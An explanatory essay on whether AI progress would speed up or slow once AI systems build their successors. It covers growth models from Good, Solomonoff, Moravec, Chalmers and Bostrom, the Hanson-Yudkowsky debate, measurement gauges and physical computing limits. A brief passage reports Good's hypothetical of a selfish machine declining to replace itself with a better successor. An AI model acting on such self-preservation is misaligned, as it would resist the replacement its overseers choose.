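# Would AI progress slow once AI systems build their own successors?

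## What the question asks and how slowing would be recognised

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. People still direct the research behind each new system, but AI systems automate a growing share of it, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Nobody has yet seen full automation, in which AI systems do every research task needed to build the next system. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". People still disagree about whether progress would accelerate in this way, continue at the same pace or slow down.

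Part of the dispute is about definitions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth with no humans involved. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation does not guarantee this, because a company's progress could slow even after machines took over all its research. An intelligence explosion, in the ordinary sense, is a self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to compress years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase more strictly, for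 capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

### How people make a new system today

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Researchers start with ideas, such as a change to the network's structure, a better training method or a cleaner set of data. They try the ideas on small models, drop most of them, and test the rest at larger scale. The final training run comes last and has two stages, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The first, pretraining, produces a raw model that can predict text. The second, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

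Most of what AI companies spend on computing power for research and development appears to go to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final run's share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and shares of spending may differ from shares of calculations performed.

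Progress therefore depends on researchers, training compute (the computing power used to train a model), experimental compute (the computing power used to test research ideas), data and algorithms. Research produces algorithms as well as using them. Their quality is measured by algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a developer needs to train a system to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5 per year.

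These inputs don't grow at the same rate. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, but the research group Epoch AI noted that data centre construction continued. Someone who tracked only the size of training runs would have seen a slowdown while the companies had more computing power than ever for everything else.

### A jump and a loop

Once AI systems can do all of the research, a company's computers supply its research labour. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model of early 2025 could afterwards probably run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Early on, many copies may be needed to match one human researcher. If the first systems need thousands of seconds of computation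 to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people.

The arrival of this workforce has an immediate, one-time effect. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In their scenario, AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking at 30 times human speed, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking. They estimate that software progress, meaning all progress that does not come from extra computing power, would then run at between 2 and 32 times its 2020 to 2024 pace, with a median of 8. The speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because ideas still need testing and the company has no more experimental compute than before.

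After the initial jump, the new workforce improves the algorithms, better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers or more capable ones, and those researchers improve the algorithms again. This loop may speed up or slow down with each turn. A very large jump is not evidence that the loop will speed up, because the jump would happen even without this feedback. A slowdown in the loop would not cancel the jump either.

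### Three paths

Eth and Davidson give a toy example in which a fixed stock of chips at first runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers are enough to double algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Whether progress slows then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Papers needed | Months taken | Time for ten doublings | Pace |
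|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | about 19 years | falls |
| 2 times | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 months | holds |
| 1.5 times | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | about 7.5 months | rises |

In every row, research gets harder, with each further improvement taking more effort than the last. Both sides accept these diminishing returns, but their existence doesn't settle whether progress would slow. That depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. Economists summarise this in one number, the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above one, the pace of progress rises.

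The bottom row implies an infinite number of doublings within eight months, so it should not be taken literally. The example ignores the fact that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and duplicate each other's results, so doubling the staff less than doubles the output. Eth and Davidson note that allowing for this would bring the rising and falling paths closer to the steady one. The example also ignores experimental compute, and it treats a gain in efficiency as a gain in headcount, which assumes that the efficiency of running models improves about as fast as the efficiency of training them. Eth and Davidson judged that the two had kept roughly level, both doubling about every six months.

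### The pace to compare it with

Human AI researchers have always worked with growing resources. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. From the outside, this looks like the middle row of the table, with hiring and spending in place of the loop. If the companies had stopped hiring and buying chips in 2023, progress would presumably have continued for a while and then slowed.

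A forecast that progress "will slow" needs a baseline. It might mean slower than in the first weeks after the jump, or slower than in recent years, when growing budgets supported progress. The second is the fair comparison, but faster software progress alone may not beat it. Davidson and Houlden assume that about half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If computing power stops growing, software has to improve twice as fast as before to keep the overall pace the same. A twofold jump, the bottom of their range, would therefore produce no overall acceleration. Their median, an eightfold jump, would make overall progress about four times as fast at first.

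A loop that is losing speed can still stay fast for a long time compared with today's rate of progress. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which AI capacity first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings yield about a thirtyfold gain in a little under a year. They put today's rate, which includes growth in hardware and spending, at very roughly 64-fold a year, or six doublings. In a more extreme case, the first doubling takes three days and each later one takes about 8% longer. The first year then brings about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, the second about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one. Measured against today's rate, which is the fair baseline, progress doesn't slow until after the third year, though it has been decelerating since the first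 week.

These cases hold computing power fixed to isolate the loop. Real companies would presumably keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that, as of November 2026, spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If progress sped up after full automation while spending also quadrupled, the speed-up alone would not show that it could continue without growth in spending.

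### Gauges of progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the quantity that the loop acts on, and nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually infer its growth by taking the growth in capability, subtracting what extra training compute would explain, and crediting the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from threefold a year for pretraining alone (a doubling every seven and a half months) to tenfold a year for the whole training process (a doubling every three and a half). With estimates this far apart, a moderate slowdown could easily go undetected.

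Test scores are easier to collect, but a test stops measuring progress once models approach the highest score it allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Scores then largely stopped rising because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

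The Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score, is meant to get round this. It uses a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. From models' scores on different benchmarks, the method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so that new, harder tests can replace old ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and a version of GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses no dates or computing budgets in the calculation, which makes a bend in the trend more informative than it would otherwise be.

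Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points to this index, so a straight line reflects exponential growth in the underlying inputs and algorithms. A straight line corresponds to the steady path in the table, and acceleration would show as an upward bend.

A third gauge is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Progress accelerated in 2024 on both the time horizon and Epoch AI's index, but by different amounts and at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April, while the time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of models trained to reason at length. A forecast that progress would accelerate by at least 50% would have been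 right if judged by the index but wrong if judged by the time horizon.

Measures of AI progress disagree partly because they respond to different stages of development. Pretraining loss, a score for how badly a raw model predicts text, doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises examples from Kaplan's post. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. If a company moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its loss curve could go flat while its models improved quickly. Loss can also improve faster than capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen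 about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but this does not show that its models' capabilities are improving seven times faster.

The other source of divergence is the kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Work that can be checked quickly and easily, such as making code run faster, suits automated research well. Judgement in messier fields may not improve at the same rate. AI research could then accelerate for years while employers and hospitals noticed little change. There is already some sign of such a gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for an employee.

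### Speed limits and ceilings

"AI progress will hit a limit" can mean that it cannot go faster than some rate, or that it cannot get past some level. If every new generation in the toy example's accelerating row needed at least a month of training, however many researchers there were, the first three doublings would still take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Each later doubling would take a month, so the tenth would arrive after about eleven and a half months instead of seven and a half. Progress would stop accelerating, but it would continue at that rate with no limit on the level it could reach.

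Suppose there is no minimum training time, and no amount of research can raise efficiency by more than ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. If nothing else slows the approach to this ceiling, the accelerating path reaches it within eight months and stops, while the slowing path takes 19 years. Progress can therefore accelerate sharply even under a low ceiling, and the existence of ceilings does not by itself show that full automation would be gradual. The distance between the starting point and the ceiling is what matters. In practice, the approach would be less abrupt. Davidson and Houlden assume that improvements get steadily harder to find as software nears its ceiling, so the pace drops well before the end.

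Parts of a system can have their own limits on improvement. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, perfect ones can only double it. Or suppose that training consists of two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to zero, the total cost of training only halves. They call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

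A stalled spurt, a shortage of compute for experiments and a true ceiling could all produce the same flattening line on a chart. Adding resources would help to tell them apart, because more chips would ease a shortage of compute but couldn't improve a kernel already running at 100% efficiency.

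## 1965 to 2014: from Good's argument to the dispute over what drives progress

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded, without equations or a timetable, that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

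The definition compares the machine with individual people, but people design computers in teams. A machine that is a better designer than any single engineer might still be worse than the laboratory that built it. This gap is fairly easy to close, because the machine's owner can run many copies of it. If the copies together are better designers than the whole laboratory, they should be able to design a better machine than the laboratory did, and the same reasoning applies to that machine.

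Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, each design may take longer than the last. Suppose each machine is 10% more capable than its designer. The first design takes a year, but each later one takes twice as long as the one before because the easy improvements have already been made. Ten generations would then take 1,023 years, and the last machine would be about 2.6 times as capable as the original designer.

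Good had already made the argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), where he expected an "explosion" once people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he described how this might happen. Engineers would first build a machine with no more potential than a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one with the potential of a baby, and a little more on one with the potential of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

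A note to the 1962 essay defines "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed. A large one-time jump in the research workforce would meet that standard even if the loop then slowed. Good also considered a ceiling on machine intelligence but thought it unlikely. The volume's editor worried that some problems might be so hard that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make progress on them, which could slow the loop even without a ceiling.

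### Solomonoff's infinity point

Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, modeled how fast the loop would run. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts when machines can do the work of human computer scientists and somebody is buying more of them every year. The model has two quantities, both set to 1 at the start: the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines (c), and the computing power that a dollar buys (x).

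The community grows as its owners buy machines. If R is the yearly spending, then dc/dt = Rx. With R at 0.1, a year's spending would buy machines equal to a tenth of the human community at constant prices, and more as prices fall.

Computing power per dollar rises because the research community works on making computers cheaper, and in Solomonoff's day it was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers, or d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where x is computing power per dollar and c is the size of the community relative to the original one. He chose A (about 0.173) so that the original community doubles x every four years. A community twice the size then doubles x in two years, and one a hundred times the size does it in about two weeks.

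Together, the two rules give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Growth now depends on the square of the community's size, and any positive amount of spending makes that size infinite in a finite time, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". With R at 0.1, the community doubles after a little over five years. It reaches ten times its original size just before year ten, a hundred times just before year eleven, and infinity a few weeks later. With ten times as much spending, the infinity point comes after about four and a half years, and with a tenth as much, after about 21.

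The infinity comes from the rule for prices, which assumes that every doubling of computing power per dollar takes the same amount of research, equal to four years' work by the original community. If each doubling instead took twice as much research as the last, the model would settle into steady exponential growth and never reach infinity. With R at 0.1, the community would eventually double about every five years. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, growth would slow.

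Solomonoff recognized this weakness. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and that the critical part of his equations was the continued exponential fall in computing costs. That fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. New technologies in sight seemed enough for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond those, he admitted, he had only faith based on past performance. He therefore forecast growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, rather than infinite growth.

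The model also leaves no time for building anything. With a community a hundred times the original size, computer makers would have to halve their costs every two weeks, which would require new designs and factories at the same pace. Solomonoff was also optimistic about collaboration. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that a machine with many times one person's processing capacity would be far more productive than an equivalent number of separate scientists, because its parts could share everything they knew. Later economists usually assume the opposite, to allow for duplicated work.

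Hans Moravec, a roboticist, tested how much of this optimism is needed for growth to reach infinity in finite time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and varied how much power each new piece of knowledge adds. If each piece multiplies computing power, as independent inventions might, the equations reach infinity. Moravec thought this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and weakened the assumption step by step. To Moravec's surprise, the equations still reached infinity until computing power was merely proportional to knowledge, which gave ordinary exponential growth.

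Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the question to one equation, in which a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some exponent. With any exponent above 1, x reaches infinity in finite time, and this takes longer the closer the exponent is to 1. If x starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year, it reaches infinity after one year with an exponent of 2, ten years with 1.1 and a hundred years with 1.01.

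The exponent in Moravec's equation corresponds to the returns to research. If efficiency rises as cumulative research effort to the power r, and machines do all the research, with their number growing in proportion to efficiency, then cumulative effort grows at a rate proportional to itself raised to the power r, which is Moravec's equation.

A growth model should not be rejected just because it produces an infinite result. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes economists who choose equations that rule out such results, on the grounds that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg objected that a model can describe growth accurately for a while and fail only near the infinity, where factors outside the model take over. On this view, an infinity in the equations marks a change of regime, but it doesn't show how far growth would get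 before the change, which is most of what people want to know.

### Technology as a whole

Moravec's titles refer to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularized the name "singularity" for the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and much faster progress once such intelligence was driving it. He relied mainly on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be a comparable leap. This is a good reason to expect a jump, but it has little bearing on whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because faster simulation does not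 stop the problems from getting harder.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, believed that the acceleration was already under way and didn't need AI to start it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) attributed it to evolution, first biological and then technological, with each stage supplying the tools for the next. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Each technology would follow an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off, and another would then take over. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, while the doubling time for computer speed per dollar had fallen from three years to about one.

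If this is right, machines that do AI research are one more stage in a very old process, and a slowdown in one technology matters little as long as another replaces it. But the evidence that a replacement will always appear comes from four changes of technology in a single industry over about a century.

Kurzweil's basic equations produce a constant growth rate, despite the name of his law of accelerating returns. In them, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. This is the only case Moravec found without runaway growth. Kurzweil got a rising growth rate by adding exponentially growing spending on computers. The extra acceleration therefore comes from outside the feedback between knowledge and computing power, and it would end if budgets stopped growing.

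### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Kurzweil's law covers a whole civilisation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) addresses a separate question, whether a single AI system could get ahead of everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in an exchange that began on a blog in 2008. They use "foom" to mean a very sudden, local takeoff.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that progress works differently when whatever makes the improvements also improves itself. Evolution produced the human brain, but people did not then use their brains to redesign evolution. They have since improved their tools, institutions and sciences with brains that stayed much the same. An AI system that could rewrite its own program would be improving its ability to make further improvements, so past growth rates would be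 a poor guide. Yudkowsky thought steady growth was the least likely outcome, because it would require each improvement to lead, on average, to almost exactly one more of the same size. With fewer than one the process would die out, and with more than one it would take off.

Moravec's equation somewhat weakens that last point, because a loop that is slightly better than balanced could look like a steady trend for a long time. Growth with an exponent of 1.01 does head for infinity, but in the example above its percentage growth rate rises by only about 11% over the first ten years.

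Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, based his argument on the history of growth. By his figures, the human population doubled roughly every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, farming societies doubled about every thousand years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth sped up each time, yet no single tribe, village or factory outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson argued that this is because growth comes from many small innovations, most of them useful only in combination with others, which people trade and copy. To outgrow everyone else, a system that improved itself in isolation would have to be better at improving all of its parts than all of them combined. Hanson thought machine intelligence might cut the economy's doubling time to weeks or months, but expected the growth to be spread across many firms and machines.

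The human brain is the best example on Yudkowsky's side. It is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on a similar plan, yet people have been to the moon. If competence came only from accumulating small innovations across an economy, such a modest change to one organ should not have made this much difference. Hanson replied that the change mattered because it let people pass on what they learned, and that the power came from the accumulated culture. The very slow growth of the hunting era fits that reply quite well. Even on Yudkowsky's reading, the example shows the value of a better brain but not repeated self-improvement, since the brains that evolution enlarged did not then enlarge themselves.

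The Industrial Revolution supports Hanson's side. It involved feedback, since steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them and machine tools made better machine tools. Britain went first and grew rich, but other countries bought its machines, hired its engineers and caught up. Yudkowsky's theory can accommodate this, because steam engines did not make the people inventing them any better at inventing. Catching up also depended on copying, and a company that used its best AI systems only for its own research, and told nobody how they worked, would reveal much less to competitors than a cotton mill did.

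Douglas Engelbart's laboratory is a smaller case but closer to AI research. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted its members to use the computer tools they built to build better ones. Hanson pointed out that the laboratory produced important inventions but its progress never reached a runaway pace. Yudkowsky replied that the tools sped up a small part of the work and that unaided human thought did the rest. If he was right, we can infer rather little about full automation from the weak feedback seen with partial automation.

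Self-modification alone doesn't guarantee a takeoff. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was designed to find useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding rules. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that it had succeeded in several fields, but that Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good rules for itself. Yudkowsky could accept Eurisko as a case where self-improvement died out. But then his argument predicts only that self-improvement will either die out or take off, and which of these happens depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

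### Chalmers's missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers made that contribution an explicit premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. An AI+ exceeds its creator by some margin. Chalmers argues that it can create a system that exceeds it by at least the same margin, that this new system can do the same, and that enough such steps lead to AI++.

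The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to get from AI+ to AI++.

Even if the thesis is true, the process might be slow. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, getting there takes 49 generations, or 98 years at two years per generation.

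Chalmers gets the speed from a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than human brains. In one illustration, each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. Measured from outside, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers calls this shortening of the cycle a "speed explosion" and stresses that it is logically independent of the intelligence explosion, though Good did not separate the two in his argument. The speed explosion matters at least as much for the pace of progress, and it depends on somebody finding a way to achieve each doubling in speed.

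Intelligence also has no agreed scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. For example, intelligence that doubles every generation on one scale rises by equal steps on a logarithmic scale. This is a reason to prefer quantities with natural units, such as algorithmic efficiency, although they capture only part of what people mean by intelligence.

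Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. The structural ones concern the loop in which systems build their successors. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, which Chalmers thought unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had just reached it. Humans might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Or returns might diminish. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

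Correlation obstacles arise if a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, improves without other valuable abilities improving too. Cunningham and colleagues later made a similar distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. Manifestation obstacles stop systems from using abilities they have. They could include wars, resource shortages, or a decision by people or the machines not to continue. Good had raised a version of the last possibility in 1962, when he suggested that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

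Chalmers thought that such a decision was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, and that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied to the worry about diminishing returns that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in output. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this example compares two designers who face the same problem, so it doesn't address what happens when a better designer faces a harder problem, which is when returns diminish. His stronger reply was that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

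### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, believed that progress would slow as the problems got harder. In a 2011 article aimed at Kurzweil, they argued that faster hardware is not enough without better software, and that software with human abilities requires a scientific understanding of human thought. They believed that brain research was running into a "complexity brake". In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they describe the brain as getting harder to understand as people learn more about it, because each closer look finds more variation among neurons. The pace of progress would therefore depend on this brake and on when new scientific theories arrived, not on accelerating returns.

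Detailed brain scans would not solve the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* cites their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight because an engineer would also need to know how the parts work together. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps. Developing human-level software would require understanding the brain in detail, finding some way to duplicate brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain well enough by 2045, the date in Kurzweil's forecast, science would have to accelerate massively.

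In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title Allen and Greaves had parodied, and appeared not to have read it. Kurzweil had argued in the book that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain, because the genome holds far too little information to specify every connection separately. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns that grow and then learn, so researchers would need to understand only those patterns and how they learn.

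Capable AI did not arrive by the route Allen and Greaves expected. Today's language models came from training large networks on text, without a detailed theory of the brain. But this doesn't show that Kurzweil's reply was entirely right either, since the networks were not copies of the brain's repeated patterns.

The complexity brake is better read as a claim that research in general has diminishing returns, which economists have since measured in many fields. Allen and Greaves were thinking of human scientists, whose numbers grow slowly. In Good's loop the research workforce grows too, so rising difficulty would slow progress only if it outpaced that growth.

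### Reinvested cognition and recalcitrance

By 2013 Yudkowsky had recast the issue roughly as a question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI developer can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, then use the resulting cognitive work to design larger, faster or better minds. The pace of progress then depends on how much new cognitive work each round of investment yields.

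This made the dispute with Hanson one that evidence might settle, and Yudkowsky looked for that evidence in the evolution of human ancestors, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. Each is an awkward fit. Brains kept growing over millions of years of human evolution, which suggests that extra brain tissue remained a net advantage, but natural selection did not become more effective at producing better brains over that time. Chip performance rose exponentially while engineers' brains stayed the same, so one might expect, as Solomonoff did, that it would have risen faster if the engineers had been speeding up too. That reasoning is less persuasive once one allows for the growing number of engineers needed to keep up the pace.

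The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the issue its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a review, Brundage (2015) explained that the title refers to a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes.

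The effort can come from the project's own staff, from the rest of the world or from the system itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system supplies most of it. Before the crossover, progress depends mainly on how many people work on the problem. Afterwards, each gain in intelligence adds noticeably to the effort behind the next gain, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to cancel this. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well not rise that quickly. For instance, if one missing insight had held up a project, recalcitrance could be low just after someone found it.

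The formula predicts nothing unless someone can say in advance how recalcitrance will change. If the only way to find a system's recalcitrance is to divide the effort by the progress, the formula is true whatever happens.

Suppose people supply a constant 100 units of design effort a year. The system starts by supplying 50 a year, and every improvement doubles its contribution. The first improvement takes 150 units of effort, or one year. The table compares the results if each later improvement takes 3 times as much effort as the one before, and if it takes 1.5 times as much.

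| Improvement | System's effort per year | Total effort per year | Effort needed, tripling | Years | Effort needed, rising by half | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 150 | 1.0 | 150 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 450 | 2.3 | 225 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 200 | 300 | 1,350 | 4.5 | 338 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 400 | 500 | 4,050 | 8.1 | 506 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 800 | 900 | 12,150 | 13.5 | 759 | 0.84 |

The system reaches the crossover at the second improvement, when its contribution matches the human effort, and by the fifth it does almost nine-tenths of the work. If recalcitrance triples each time, the wait for an improvement still lengthens from one year to more than 13, because optimization power grows only sixfold over the table while recalcitrance grows 81-fold. Progress can therefore slow even after the system becomes the main contributor to its own improvement.

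When recalcitrance rises by half with each improvement, progress slows a little before it accelerates. Human effort is fixed, so doubling the system's contribution at first raises total effort by only a third, less than the rise in recalcitrance. Later, the system supplies nearly all the effort, so each doubling of its contribution almost doubles the total. Anyone who timed only the first three improvements would have expected progress to keep slowing.

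## Since 1961: the limits set by physics and by the theory of computation

None of these models includes a point at which improvement has to stop. In Bostrom's formula, enough effort always produces another gain. But the laws of physics limit hardware, and no algorithm can become more efficient forever, so at some level of efficiency new ideas would stop helping. Estimates of that level range from a few hundred times today's efficiency to more than 10³⁰ times, depending on which limit is considered.

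### The energy cost of computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1. Under the laws of physics, two different states never become exactly the same state, so the difference passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

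Current AI chips use far more energy per operation than the minimum needed to erase one bit. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips performs 1.4 × 10²¹ training operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which works out to 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses about 25 million times that minimum. This overstates the gap somewhat, because even a simple multiplication erases many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an ideal chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per operation. If each switch erases one bit, the gap shrinks to roughly 8,000-fold to 800,000-fold.

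Conventional chips can't close most of that gap. A transistor that stores a bit reliably probably needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, and a conventional chip loses most of that energy as heat whenever the transistor switches. Charging and discharging the wires between transistors probably accounts for most of the energy a modern chip uses. To estimate the limit for conventional chips, Ho and colleagues set a plausible range for each quantity, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the supply, and drew random combinations. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way.

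That limit is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, a leading AI chip at the time, and about 340 times that of the Rubin site. The second ratio is larger partly because it counts all of the site's power, not just the chips'. The efficiency of this kind of chip had been doubling about every 2.7 years, so the roughly eight remaining doublings would take a little over twenty years. If AI researchers did the work ten times faster, and factories could keep up, conventional chips would reach that limit in about two years.

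The limit sets a minimum cost for computing, but it doesn't cap total computing power, because a company can build more power stations. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and electricity prices stayed the same, computing would become 11 times cheaper. The remaining gain in efficiency would make it 207 times cheaper again, or about 2,300 times in all. After that, spending on power would have to grow in proportion to the amount of computing.

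New kinds of hardware could go further. Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information. Switching a bit to its opposite loses nothing, because a second switch restores it. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can consist entirely of such reversible steps. Ho and colleagues left reversible, optical and analogue chips out of their estimate, so it is a limit on only one technology. Kurzweil would expect another technology to take over when the industry reached that limit.

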